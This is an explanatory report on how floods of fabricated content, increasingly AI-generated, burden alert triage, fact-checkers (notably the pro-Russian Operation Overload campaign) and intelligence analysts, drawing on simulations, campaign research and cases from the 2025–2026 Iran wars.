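A fixed ranking is easy to exploit. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) simulated a contest between an attacker and a defender who can investigate only some of the alerts on a computer network. The simulation used recorded traffic and Suricata, a popular detection program, with false alarms scaled up to about 92,000 every half hour. In one comparison, the defender had time to investigate 1,000. The attacker knew how the defender chose alerts and which ones the defender had already investigated.

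Against this attacker, following Suricata's priority ranking did worse than dividing the checks evenly among alert types, because the attacker could choose attacks whose alerts the defender rarely opened. Tong and colleagues then used machine learning to develop a partly random policy that adjusts to the alerts waiting. It did about 50% better than the even division. In a second simulation, on credit-card fraud, it typically beat the alternatives by at least 25%. But this advantage depended on a capable attacker. When the attacker picked the most damaging frauds without planning ahead, an older method did 8% to 13% better.

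A news desk could copy the random element by drawing, say, four of its 20 daily checks from all the claims it receives. While its triage works well, the desk would check about one fewer genuine claim a day. But every kind of claim would have some chance of being checked, and the desk could discover what its triage has been rejecting. If an attacker has already learned to meet the triage criteria, the random checks would not reduce the number of genuine claims checked.

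### What false alarms do to the people checking them

The arithmetic so far assumes that checkers' speed and accuracy don't depend on how many fakes they see. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an experiment that tested this by asking 51 people to classify 50 security alerts each as true or false. Half the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 86% were false for the other 26. There was no time limit, and the median participant finished in about 16 minutes.

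*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports that the group with more false alarms was 40% slower and had 47% lower precision, comparing medians. Precision is the share of alerts a person calls true that are true. Much of that drop may have occurred simply because a smaller share of the group's alerts were true. A person who flags 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones has a precision of 80% when half the alerts are true, but only 39% when seven in 50 are. The experiment found no significant difference in how well the groups spotted true alerts, but it could easily have missed a modest effect because one group had only seven true alerts per person.

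The slowdown is more worrying for a desk. If people checking news claims took 40% longer on each claim, the 20-a-day desk would manage about 14 a day and would fall behind even with 16 arriving. A flood of fakes would then reduce the checking rate μ while raising the arrival rate λ. But this is one small experiment on a different task, and the participants sorted alerts in seconds rather than investigating them.

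### Deliberate inattention

The desk's checker finishes each claim before starting another. People who monitor alarms often can't, because the next alarm interrupts them. In a 2021 paper, *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, Linan Huang and Quanyan Zhu of New York University model what happens when an attacker exploits those interruptions.

The attacker sends a mixture of real attacks and feints, which are harmless actions intended to set off alarms. Each one triggers an alert with a label, such as the part of the system it concerns, but the alert doesn't show whether the attack is real. A human operator has to inspect it and classify it as real, a feint, or unknown. In the model's simplest version, a correct decision requires a minimum inspection time, τ. Without help, the operator drops the current inspection whenever a new alert appears, so frequent feints can keep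 the operator from finishing any inspection.

Huang and Zhu propose software that highlights every m-th alert and makes the others inconspicuous. The operator can then work on one alert until the next highlighted one arrives. A larger m allows more time for each inspection but leaves a larger share of alerts undecided, because the operator ignores m − 1 of every m.

The model assigns a benefit to correct decisions and a penalty to wrong or missing ones. In the numerical example, 60% of the attacks are feints, and an operator with enough time recognises every feint and 90% of the real attacks. As m rises, the chance that an inspection fails to reach the right answer falls towards 4%, but the penalty from ignored alerts grows. When the penalty for leaving an alert undecided is about as large as the benefit of a correct decision, the total risk falls as m goes from 1 to about 4, then rises.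 The operator therefore does best by deliberately ignoring some alerts, even though some of them are real attacks. The paper calls this the "law of rational risk-reduction inattention".

The benefit comes from finishing inspections. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, the chance that the operator has at least τ for an inspection is

e^(−βτ) × [1 + βτ + (βτ)²/2! + … + (βτ)^(m−1)/(m−1)!]

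Suppose βτ is 2, meaning that two alerts arrive on average in the time needed to inspect one. The middle column below applies the paper's formula. The last column is an illustration based on that formula, not a result from the paper. It divides the chance by m to show how many of every 100 arriving alerts get an adequate inspection.

| Operator inspects | Chance of enough time | Adequate inspections per 100 alerts |
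|---|---|---|
| every alert (m = 1) | 14% | 14 |
| every 2nd alert | 41% | 20 |
| every 3rd alert | 68% | 23 |
| every 4th alert | 86% | 21 |
| every 5th alert | 95% | 19 |

Operators finish the most inspections when they inspect every third alert, about two-thirds more than when they try to inspect them all. An operator who was never interrupted and always had another alert waiting could finish 50 of every 100. When claims can wait, as they usually can on a fact-checking desk, protecting checkers from interruption may therefore work better than any fixed rule about which claims to skip.

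Inattention helps in only some versions of the model. If the cost of leaving an alert undecided far exceeds the gain from a correct decision, the paper finds that risk rises with m from the start and recommends that the operator inspect as many alerts as possible, however briefly. This finding depends partly on the model discounting future costs by the number of inspections rather than by elapsed time. Because an inspection at m = 4 carries the costs of four alerts and one at m = 1 carries the cost of one, this discounting makes skipping alerts look worse than it would over an ordinary working day.

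All of these results are numerical. Huang and Zhu chose the arrival rates, costs and probabilities, and they did not measure how people behave.

*RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) applies a later version of the model to industrial control rooms. An attacker might repeatedly try to log in to a database with wrong passwords as a feint, to distract the operator from a warning that the temperature of a nuclear reactor is slowly changing. While the operator inspects one alert, the software mutes between zero and three of the alerts that follow. It chooses the number based on the label of the alert being inspected, and learns from the operator's responses. In the model, the operator works less efficiently when too many alerts arrive during an inspection, but can still notice a muted alert and switch to it. Labels are imperfect, so some feints look critical and some real attacks look minor.

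In simulations, this strategy cut the model's measure of risk by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alert. The paper also derives a "product principle of attention", under which risk depends on the arrival rate multiplied by the time each inspection takes. An attacker can therefore do the same harm by sending twice as many feints or by making each one take twice as long to recognise. A few dozen careful forgeries could disrupt the desk as much as a thousand crude rumours.

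Muting alerts works much less well when feints are easy to produce. Huang and Zhu gave the attacker a fixed budget and compared different mixtures of feints and real attacks. When a feint used half as much of the budget as a real attack, the most damaging mixture was about half and half, and muting alerts still helped. When a feint used a tenth as much, a higher share of feints always did more damage, and muting alerts brought no benefit once feints made up over 80% of the attacks. Generative AI moves plausible fakes closer to the second case, and 95% of the 200 claims in the desk example are fabricated. The exact threshold may not carry over from a simulated control room to a newsroom, but deliberately ignoring some claims is probably a poor defence against a flood of very easily produced fakes unless something else removes most of them first.

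### How real desks differ

These models leave out several things that help real checkers, the largest of which is repetition. If the 190 fakes are 19 rumours that a language model has written in ten versions each, there are 29 different claims to check, including the 10 genuine ones. A desk that recognises the copies reaches about seven genuine claims with its 20 checks, instead of one. It loses this advantage if the attacker invents a new story each time.

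A checker can also reuse old work, so a claim that took a day to check the first time may take five minutes when it reappears. In the models, every claim is new, but a desk with a well-organised archive, or software that matches new claims to old checks, gets faster as the archive grows.

Many claims are safe to ignore, like the 66 low-risk items among the 112 that Full Fact examined. If the desk could set aside the same share of its 190 fakes at a glance, 78 would remain, and 20 checks would reach about 2.3 genuine claims. Claims also lose importance over time, so a real backlog doesn't grow forever. The desk eventually deletes a rumour about yesterday's traffic, but it may also delete a warning that nobody opened in time to act on it.

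The single checker is also a simplification. A team of 20 people who each spend a day on a claim also completes 20 a day, but it can't answer in a quarter of a day on average, because each check takes a full day. It still falls behind once more than 20 claims a day need checking. Claims also arrive less regularly than in the simplest queue model. A war, an election or a terrorist attack brings many at once, so a desk with enough staff for an average week can be overloaded on the days when its answers matter most.

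## Operation Overload: flooding fact-checkers with requests

The real case closest to cognitive denial-of-service is a pro-Russian campaign that makes fake news items and asks newsrooms and fact-checkers to verify them. Antibot4Navalny, a group of Russian activists, and the French news agency AFP exposed part of it in January 2024 and called it Matryoshka. Microsoft tracks it as Storm-1679. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a London-based nonprofit that tracks disinformation, found that the campaign was also emailing fact-checkers, and renamed it Operation Overload. They published reports in June 2024, September 2024 and June 2025.

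### How a fake reaches a fact-checker

The June 2024 report *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 250 fakes. Over 150 were short videos, mostly old YouTube footage with new subtitles, and more than 85% of the videos carried the logo of a real Western news outlet. One video with the logo of the German channel BR24 claimed that a Ukrainian refugee had stolen tropical fish from the Berlin aquarium, eaten them and ended up in hospital. The photograph of the supposed thief came from a Russian dating site.

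The collection also included 53 photographs of graffiti, nearly all about Ukraine. Hannes Mareen, an image forensics researcher at Ghent University, found signs of forgery in 42 of them. Mareen thought a designer had probably drawn the graffiti in ordinary software and laid it over photographs of real walls, because AI image generators usually struggled with lettering and perspective.

The operators post each fake on Russian-language Telegram channels, then on Kremlin-aligned websites, and then on X, where their accounts work in pairs. On 2 February 2024, one account posted a fake film poster about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, supposedly from the German broadcaster DW. A few hours later, a second account began replying to fact-checkers and news outlets with a link to the poster. It soon posted 128 replies aimed at more than 140 organisations. Some of the operators' accounts were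 new, while others seem to have been hijacked from people who had stopped using them years earlier.

Several fakes often support one story. A forged photograph of graffiti may appear inside a forged screenshot of the newspaper *Le Parisien*, so a fact-checker seems to have both a picture and a press report. Atanasova and colleagues call this "content amalgamation". A checker who searches for the story finds it in several formats on several sites, and may conclude that it is spreading on its own.

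Sending requests to fact-checkers is the last step of the operation. Someone posing as a concerned citizen writes from a Gmail account, with a subject line such as "Please check". The email briefly describes the claim and lists links, mostly to Telegram. If the fact-checker publishes a debunk, it amplifies the fake by bringing it to readers who would never have seen the Telegram channel.

### What the operators want

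The operators may want to waste fact-checkers' time, to get publicity, or both. The best direct evidence is for publicity. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with an assessment of its claims. The sender answered politely and asked whether the work could be "seen by as many people as possible", which suggests that wasting the journalist's time was not the only aim.

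Atanasova and colleagues also followed one fake that accounts reposted rapidly until fact-checkers debunked it. The accounts then stopped, apart from occasional reposts weeks later. Indicator, a publication about online deception, says both findings support the publicity theory, but considers the second speculative unless other fakes followed the same pattern.

The evidence that the operators want to exhaust fact-checkers is mostly indirect and comes from the number and regularity of requests and the choice of recipients. The content of many fakes suggests otherwise, because a story about stolen aquarium fish is quick to refute and entertaining to write up. A plausible allegation that nobody could settle would be a better way to occupy a specialist for a week.

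The operators may also want to impress whoever pays them. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) describes earlier research linking the campaign to the Social Design Agency and Struktura, two Russian companies that run influence campaigns for the Russian presidential administration. The link rests on similar methods, shared distribution networks and a leaked presentation that lists one of the campaign's Telegram channels. If the link is real, the contractors could use press coverage as evidence that they were having an effect, whether or not readers believed the fakes.

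### How many requests they sent

Published counts of the campaign's emails range from 221 to 170,000. The lower count covers emails that 20 organisations had shared with the researchers by the June 2024 report. That report's better-known figure, more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries, counts those the operators mentioned on X. Some were included only because a reply on X tags everyone named in the original post.

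CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), a summary of that report, counts nearly 2,400 posts on X, or about three per organisation. The true average was probably higher, because one post can mention several organisations and the researchers had complete data for only 35 of the 100 accounts they identified. The figure still suggests that most of the 800 organisations received only a few requests on X.

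In *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster (2024) obtained a list of 245 email addresses that the operators had used. They multiplied the number of emails CheckFirst had received by the number of addresses, and estimated that the operators sent 71,000 emails between January and the start of September. This implies that CheckFirst received about 290.

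CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a summary of the June 2025 report, counts over 700 emails since September 2024. Gilbert's WIRED article about the same research, *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, gives a figure of up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients. The two figures are consistent if the researchers again multiplied the number of emails by the number of recipients, because 700 × 245 is 171,500. The 170,000 would then be a maximum that assumes every address received every email.

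| Period | Emails the researchers had | Estimated total sent |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to May 2024 | 221 | none given |
| January to September 2024 | about 290 (implied) | 71,000 |
| September 2024 to May 2025 | over 700 | up to 170,000 |

The organisations that shared their emails in 2024 had mostly received identical ones, but the operators began writing to organisations at different times. Croatian fact-checkers noticed the campaign in August 2023, while a Montenegrin group began receiving emails only around early 2024. *Operation “Overload”*, by Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that was also a recipient, counts 120 emails between June 2023 and June 2024.

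Each recipient got at most about 700 emails in nine months, or fewer than four per working day, and Debunk.org received four on its busiest days. That many emails are easy to handle without a spam filter, and the burden comes from investigating the requests. If a typical check takes about a day, a five-person fact-checking desk that investigated four requests every day would have one person left for everything else. The campaign therefore resembles an application-layer attack more than a volume flood.

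### AI tools and the rise in output

Gilbert reports that the researchers counted 230 pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, a rise from about 19 a month to at least 65. Videos increased from 150 to 367, and the researchers found that most of the later ones used AI.

The researchers identified one tool by name, Flux AI, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. SightEngine, a commercial detector, gave a 99% likelihood that Flux had made several pictures purporting to show Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. The researchers then used Flux to produce very similar pictures, with prompts such as "angry Muslim men".

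The operators also cloned voices. In February 2025 they took a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, talking about a prize, and replaced the sound so that she appeared to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD.

The researchers attribute the rise in output to free AI tools of this kind. That is plausible, but the timing is less clear than it appears from the two totals. In the September 2024 update, Atanasova and colleagues found more than 200 posts on just two of the campaign's Telegram channels between June and August 2024, nearly 70 a month, so output had probably already risen by the Paris Olympics. The operators were using some AI by then, including a clone of Elon Musk's voice in a fake documentary series called "Olympics Has Fallen". By 2025 the researchers were also finding fakes on more platforms, which would have raised their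 count even if production had stayed the same.

AI probably contributed less to the campaign's speed. In April 2024, when the operators still relied mainly on recycled footage, they posted a fake New York Times video about American weapons for Ukraine within about a day of a US House vote on military aid.

### What the requests cost

Nobody has published how many hours fact-checkers spent on the campaign, and the nearest measure is a count of articles. For about 50 of the fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news organisations, and thought the total for their whole collection would be at least two to three times higher. CheckFirst took the 250 articles as a sign that the campaign had achieved its goals in its first months. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, judged that the campaign had achieved "moderate success", but cited the same 250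 articles.

If each article took a full day, the 250 would take one person about a working year, and three times as many would take three years. Spread over dozens of organisations, that is a noticeable burden but hardly a crippling one. The real figure could be lower, because some of the articles only reported another outlet's debunk. Ukrainian organisations such as StopFake, which were among the most active, also routinely follow Russian propaganda and would probably have checked some of the fakes without being asked. The figure could also be higher, because the count leaves out emails that someone investigated without publishing anything.

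Some of the cost was avoidable. Certain stories attracted dozens of articles, as one organisation after another debunked the same fake.

Recipients' accounts are mixed. Debunk.org says the effect on its work was significant, but doesn't say how many hours it lost or name any investigation that it delayed or dropped. *Operation Overload in SEE*, an article from the Southeast European fact-checking network SEECheck, quotes Darvin Murić of the Montenegrin group Raskrinkavanje as saying that "every wasted minute could have been spent much more productively", but the emails did not disrupt the newsroom's overall work. None of these accounts identifies a true and important story that a newsroom missed because of the campaign, so they show that fact-checkers lost time, but not that the public missed good information as a result.

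### How fact-checkers adapted

SEECheck found that by about early 2025 the campaign was "still active" but "no longer overloading" fact-checkers in the region. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian organisation Faktograf recalled that the first few emails looked like genuine enquiries, but then suspicious attachments and Telegram links began to appear. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje, in Serbia, described later emails as "a pretty stereotypical bot job". They were always in English and full of links and words such as "scandal" and "shock".

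Fact-checkers across Europe warned each other about the emails, and more than 20 organisations shared the ones they had received with CheckFirst and Reset Tech. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels-based nonprofit, coordinated the exchange. Once they compared inboxes, they could see that supposedly unconnected citizens were sending everyone the same questions, a pattern that a single desk might have taken months to confirm. The June 2024 report then published a guide to recognising the emails, including the typical Gmail address made of a first name, a surname and a number. A recipient who knows the signs can deal with a request in a few seconds when it might otherwise have taken a day.

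CheckFirst asks journalists not to report on isolated fakes without explaining the campaign behind them. One article about the campaign can cover hundreds of fakes, and it gives each claim less of the publicity the operators seem to want. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, goes further. Its report *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) recommends reporting on the campaign only if real users engage with it in notable numbers, its tactics change, or large datasets reveal patterns that could help others detect it.

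SEECheck relied mainly on interviews with three fact-checkers in countries that were not among the campaign's main targets. French and German newsrooms may have had a harder time. When EU DisinfoLab announced a webinar with the CheckFirst and Reset Tech researchers, it described the campaign as "going stronger than ever", with record numbers on every measure. This need not contradict SEECheck, because those measures include how much content the operators produced and how many people they targeted, while SEECheck asked what recipients did with the content.

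Fact-checkers who learn to recognise the pattern may also dismiss genuine tips. The June 2024 report advises journalists to be particularly wary of unknown people who send unsolicited links about Ukraine or Russia, but a real witness with a video from a Ukrainian town could easily fit that description. No one seems to have counted how many tips fact-checkers have wrongly discarded this way. Radojević warned of a different danger, that staff may receive harmless emails for months, stop worrying about them, and then click on one that installs spyware.

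### How many people saw the fakes

Ignoring the requests is safer if few people see the fakes. ISD examined about 300 of the campaign's accounts on X, Bluesky and TikTok from April to June 2025. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and the other two platforms had removed more than 90%. ISD found no substantial engagement from real users with the remaining posts. Those on Bluesky averaged less than one like each, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which usually means bots were involved.

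This evidence is incomplete. The analysts could judge engagement only on posts that the platforms had left up, and they did not collect data from Telegram channels, whose audience they thought was mainly Russian-speaking. Gilbert reports that videos from 13 TikTok accounts had three million views before the platform demoted them, although bots may account for some of those views.

A fake can also spread widely when it fits an existing political fight. The Washington Post's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling then it targeted USAID* (2025) describes how the campaign turned to the US foreign aid agency while the Trump administration was dismantling it. Reach is a poor measure of the burden on fact-checkers, since an email can waste an hour of their time even if the public never sees the video it links to.

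### The campaign in late 2026

The operators were still active in summer 2026, when Smirnova and Meyer, of the German research organisation CeMAS, documented 141 different videos about German state and local elections between 30 June and 28 August. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians from five parties of things such as murder, corruption and addiction. Germany's domestic intelligence service warned about the campaign in August. The operators were producing about 70 videos a month on one country's elections, more than the roughly 40 a month that researchers had counted on all subjects in 2024–25.

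In September, *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reported 16 videos in which American celebrities appeared to tell people not to vote for Democrats. The operators had used real footage, altered the sound and added CNN's logo, much as they had with Bourdon.

The campaign's persistence is weak evidence of success, because the videos and emails are cheap to produce and the operators may have other audiences in mind. The campaign probably stopped working well as a way to tie up experienced fact-checkers once they learned to recognise it, but it may still work on newsrooms outside their networks. Ilić warned that other journalists might not realise what they were dealing with, and each time the operators target a new country, they reach people who have never seen one of the emails.

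The operators could also make the emails much harder to recognise by having a language model write to each fact-checker in their own language, in a different style every time. According to Gilbert, the researchers found in 2025 that the fakes were largely AI-made but the text of the emails was not.

Even with better-worded requests, fact-checkers could still tell that something was wrong if 20 of them compared notes and found that 20 strangers had asked about the same video. To prevent this, the operators would have to send each desk a different fake, which AI makes practical. But then no story would seem to be appearing everywhere at once, and fact-checkers would lose much of their reason to investigate.

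## Intelligence analysts: finding real signals among fabricated ones

Intelligence analysts had trouble picking out true warnings long before AI. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter used "signal" for evidence of a particular danger, and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory material around it. One signal was a message asking Japan's consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay in Pearl Harbor. The message stands out in hindsight, but Japanese agents were also reporting on ships in many other ports, and much good evidence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia, which Japan also carried out.

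The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because the remedies cause other problems. An agency that issues warnings on weaker evidence will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and officials will start to ignore it. Israel partly mobilised in spring 1973 against an Egyptian attack that never came, and its leaders then hesitated over similar signs before the real attack in October. Betts blamed the officials who receive intelligence more often than the analysts who write it. He also observed that people rely more on what they already believe when the evidence is ambiguous.

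### Deception that adds doubt

Most of the noise before Pearl Harbor was true information about something else, but an enemy can also add noise on purpose. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a report for the CIA, distinguishes between two kinds of deception.

A misleading deception makes the target sure of one wrong answer. Before invading the Soviet Union in 1941, Germany passed off its build-up on the border as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. It also exploited Stalin's belief that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking. An ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies simulated threats to Scandinavia, Italy, the eastern Mediterranean and other parts of France. The Germans found some threats more plausible than others, but kept forces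 in Norway and the Balkans that they needed in Normandy.

An unsure commander may wait for more information, which gives the deceiver time, or spread troops thinly to cover every possibility. A US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists lists delayed decisions and "operational paralysis" among the expected effects.

A flood of AI-generated content fits mainly into the ambiguity-increasing type of deception. To mislead a target, a deceiver has to build up one false story and keep contradictory evidence hidden, which is why wartime planners insisted on strict secrecy and central control. A flood has many authors, including governments on both sides, partisans, and people who want advertising money, and their stories conflict. These conflicts would ruin a misleading deception, but they add to the target's uncertainty. Daniel and colleagues count only deliberate misrepresentation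 as deception, so much of the material in a flood falls outside their definition, though analysts still have to deal with it.

They also require that the lies be plausible enough, and matter enough to the target, that the target can't ignore them, and many fakes fail this condition. A thousand videos of absurd explosions may create less doubt than five credible reports that an airfield is out of action. A deceiver also can't count on doubt to cause delay. If Betts is right about ambiguity, some leaders will respond to a confusing flood by doing what they already wanted to do.

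### The horse-race experiment

More information can make analysts surer without making them more accurate. The best-known evidence is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic, which the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer describes in the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999). Slovic gave eight experienced horse-race handicappers a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight a horse would carry. Each chose the 5 they would most want for predicting a race, then the 10, 20 and 40 most useful. They then received real data on 40 past races, with nothing to identify the horses. For each race, they predicted the top five finishers in order four times, using 5, 10, 20 and 40 items, and gave their confidence each time.

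On average, the handicappers' accuracy stayed the same however much information they had. Three became less accurate as the information increased, two became more accurate and three did not change. All eight became steadily more confident. With five items of information, their confidence had roughly matched their accuracy, so the additional items made them overconfident.

Eight people is a small sample, and Slovic's manuscript was unpublished, but Heuer cites similar results in other fields. In one study, 32 psychologists read a case file in four instalments and answered 25 questions about the person's character after each. As they read more, they became much more confident but barely more accurate.

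Slovic was interested in more than racing. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) quotes a 1973 paper in which Slovic describes the subject as "the stresses caused by information overload". But the experiment left out most of what makes a flood harmful, because all the data were true and the handicappers had chosen the items themselves. It can't show how much accuracy analysts lose when some of the evidence is fabricated, or how often they miss a warning.

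Fabricated reports could also either raise or lower an analyst's confidence. Fifty fakes that agree with each other might produce the handicappers' overconfidence. Heuer notes that contradictory information sometimes lowers an analyst's confidence, so fifty conflicting fakes might leave the analyst unwilling to commit to any conclusion.

If five well-chosen items support a judgment as well as 40, an analyst can ignore a lot of polluted material and lose little, provided the five are sound. This is easier when the question is well defined, as in Heuer's example of a military division's combat readiness, where analysts broadly agree on what to look for. For a question such as whether a government will survive the year, nobody can give the analyst a list of the variables that matter, and a flood can hide the important ones.

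### One satellite picture, from collection to briefing

Open-source intelligence already accounts for a significant part of Western intelligence work, according to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal. Fakes create work for the analysts who use it. During the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted two satellite pictures on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the second picture was AI-generated.

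An analyst looking for news of strikes on American bases would first have to collect the post and copies of it in several languages. The analyst would also have to separate useful accounts from impostors. DW found one X account publishing fake pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar under the stolen logo of MizarVision, a real satellite-imagery company in Shanghai.

Analysts next filter the material, deciding what deserves a closer look. They can discard most AI content because it is irrelevant to their question. But they couldn't safely discard this picture, because losing a radar might affect how well American forces could detect incoming missiles.

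Corroboration means comparing the picture with other evidence. Here, the "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025 of a US naval base in Bahrain, not Qatar. Another clue, reported by Chopra (2026) in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, was that a row of cars stood in exactly the same positions in the genuine image and in the fake one, which supposedly showed the base a year later, after an attack.

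After exposing the fake, the analyst still has to assess what happened at the base. Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, and authentic pictures from the satellite companies Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage. An analyst who correctly identified the fake but inferred from it that the base was intact would have been wrong. A forged picture normally provides no evidence either way about the event it depicts.

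Finally, the analyst has to brief a commander, who may have already seen the false image. An analyst who reports that "Iran hit the base in Bahrain" now has to explain why the best-known image of the damage is false and why they trust the others. In Small Wars Journal, Kelly Ihme of the US Army War College argues that synthetic content also makes it harder to catalogue and distribute open-source reports without losing readers' trust. Ihme recommends standard policies for handling reports that contain AI content or that analysts have found to be free of it.

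### Many sources with one origin

Analysts usually trust a report more when a second source confirms it, and deceivers know this. An Allied deception planner quoted by Daniel and colleagues advised in 1944 that an enemy will not act on information from one source unless at least one other confirms it. In false corroboration, several sources appear to confirm a report independently but all got their information from the same place.

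Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that an army is preparing to attack, and that a report of troops moving is three times as likely to appear if the army is preparing as if it isn't. One report raises the chance to 25%. Five independent reports raise it to 96%. If four of the five only repeat the first, the chance is still 25%, but an analyst who mistakes them for independent reports will put it at 96%.

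| Origins behind the five reports | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| One | 25% |
| Two | 50% |
| Five | 96% |

This can happen without AI, even to careful organisations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that pictures from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards reached *Der Spiegel*, *Die Zeit*, *Stern* and other German outlets during the war. An Iranian photographer admitted feeding them into the outlets' supply chain without labelling their source. A reader who saw the pictures in several respected publications might have thought that each picture desk had vouched for them separately.

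To avoid this mistake, an analyst has to count origins instead of reports, tracing each report back until it leads to the same source as another or can't be traced further. Copied wording used to make this easier, but a language model can reword every copy, and an image generator can supply a picture of the same invented event from another angle.

Analysts can also err by being too suspicious. If five real witnesses wrote the five reports but the analyst assumed that one operator had written them all, the estimate would stay at 25% when it should have been 96%.

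### Discarding something genuine

When most items are false, an analyst can be highly accurate and still miss every genuine warning. In the earlier example of 200 claims, ten of which were genuine, an analyst who dismissed them all would be right 95% of the time.

Some historical evidence suggests that suspicious officials make this mistake. Daniel and colleagues cite a survey of ten intelligence "windfalls", in which one side suddenly obtained apparently valuable enemy secrets. Five were genuine and five were plants. The recipients accepted all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine windfalls as too good to be true, so they judged only one of the ten correctly, which is worse than chance. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, and they may be unusual. But they suggest that deceivers take care to make their material believable, while genuine secrets often arrive in implausible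 ways.

Telling analysts to be more suspicious may not help. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach*, Heuer concludes that better collection and greater alertness to deception are often not enough, and recommends analytical aids and a dedicated counterdeception staff.

Recent cases of people rejecting genuine evidence mostly involve the public. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes the aftermath of American strikes on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts immediately called it AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed it was authentic.

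A government's own fakes can discredit its true claims. Alimardani told the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact that Iran had illustrated real deaths with fabricated pictures, and that people who denied the bombing could then cite the exposed fakes to support their denial.

According to Alimardani and Rigot, people in Iran distrusted Israeli warnings of coming strikes during the shorter war of June 2025, some of which were vague or inaccurate, and AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside them. This is close to cognitive denial-of-service, because people needed to know quickly whether a warning was real and had few ways to find out. But Alimardani and Rigot trace much of the distrust to decades of official lying, and an internet blackout also kept people from checking. They don't estimate how many people ignored a genuine warning because of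 AI.

### How many fakes the Iran war produced

In the 2025 war, the flood of AI fakes began about a day after the first explosions in Tehran on 13 June, once Iran had retaliated. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking group, had expected old images to appear after the explosions. Writing for EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, it reports that it instead found authentic pictures from residents, some of which people wrongly called fake.

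Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, reports that the New York Times identified over 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the 2026 war in about two weeks. They showed explosions that never happened, ruined streets in places nobody had attacked, and protests by troops who did not exist. Dale, in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, contrasts them with the crude or mislabelled fakes common after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Those older types reappeared in 2026 alongside good-quality video made to order.

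Brookings, a US research organisation, found more than 5,000 Community Notes on X that mentioned AI after the war began. Such notes rose from 1.5% of all Community Notes at the time of the 2024 American election to 7–8% in early 2026. These figures probably overstate the number of fakes. Many notes may concern copies of the same video, some users call genuine footage AI, and the search terms included "bot" and "Gemini", which can appear in notes about other things.

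The New York Times figure of 110 items is a minimum. If each item took a full day to check, they would keep eleven people busy for two working weeks. That would overwhelm a small fact-checking group, and AFP (2026) reports that the volume of fakes has "largely outpaced" professional fact-checkers' capacity. A large intelligence agency could find eleven people, but it would have a harder time spotting those 110 items within hours among everything else it collects.

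Nobody seems to have published measurements of how long checking took during the war, but the dates of one case give a rough idea. On 1 March, accounts on X posted videos that supposedly showed the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire after an Iranian attack. US Central Command posted about it the same day, and the fact-checking site Lead Stories traced a video to an old game. PolitiFact was consulting sources for an article by 2 March. This was an easy case, however, because the carrier's owner could say what had happened to it.

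News organisations often have much less than a day. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, written during the 2025 war, describes a "golden window" of about 30 minutes after a major event, before old and unrelated videos swamp the genuine eyewitness footage. This estimate comes from a practitioner and concerns recycled video more than AI, though the article predicts that AI will shorten the window.

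Some open-source work continued with little trouble. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that analysts detected an early slowdown of oil tankers around the Strait of Hormuz and the closure of airspace across the region. Fake videos interfere little with this work because it depends on tracking large numbers of ships and aircraft.

### Whether a fake changed any decision

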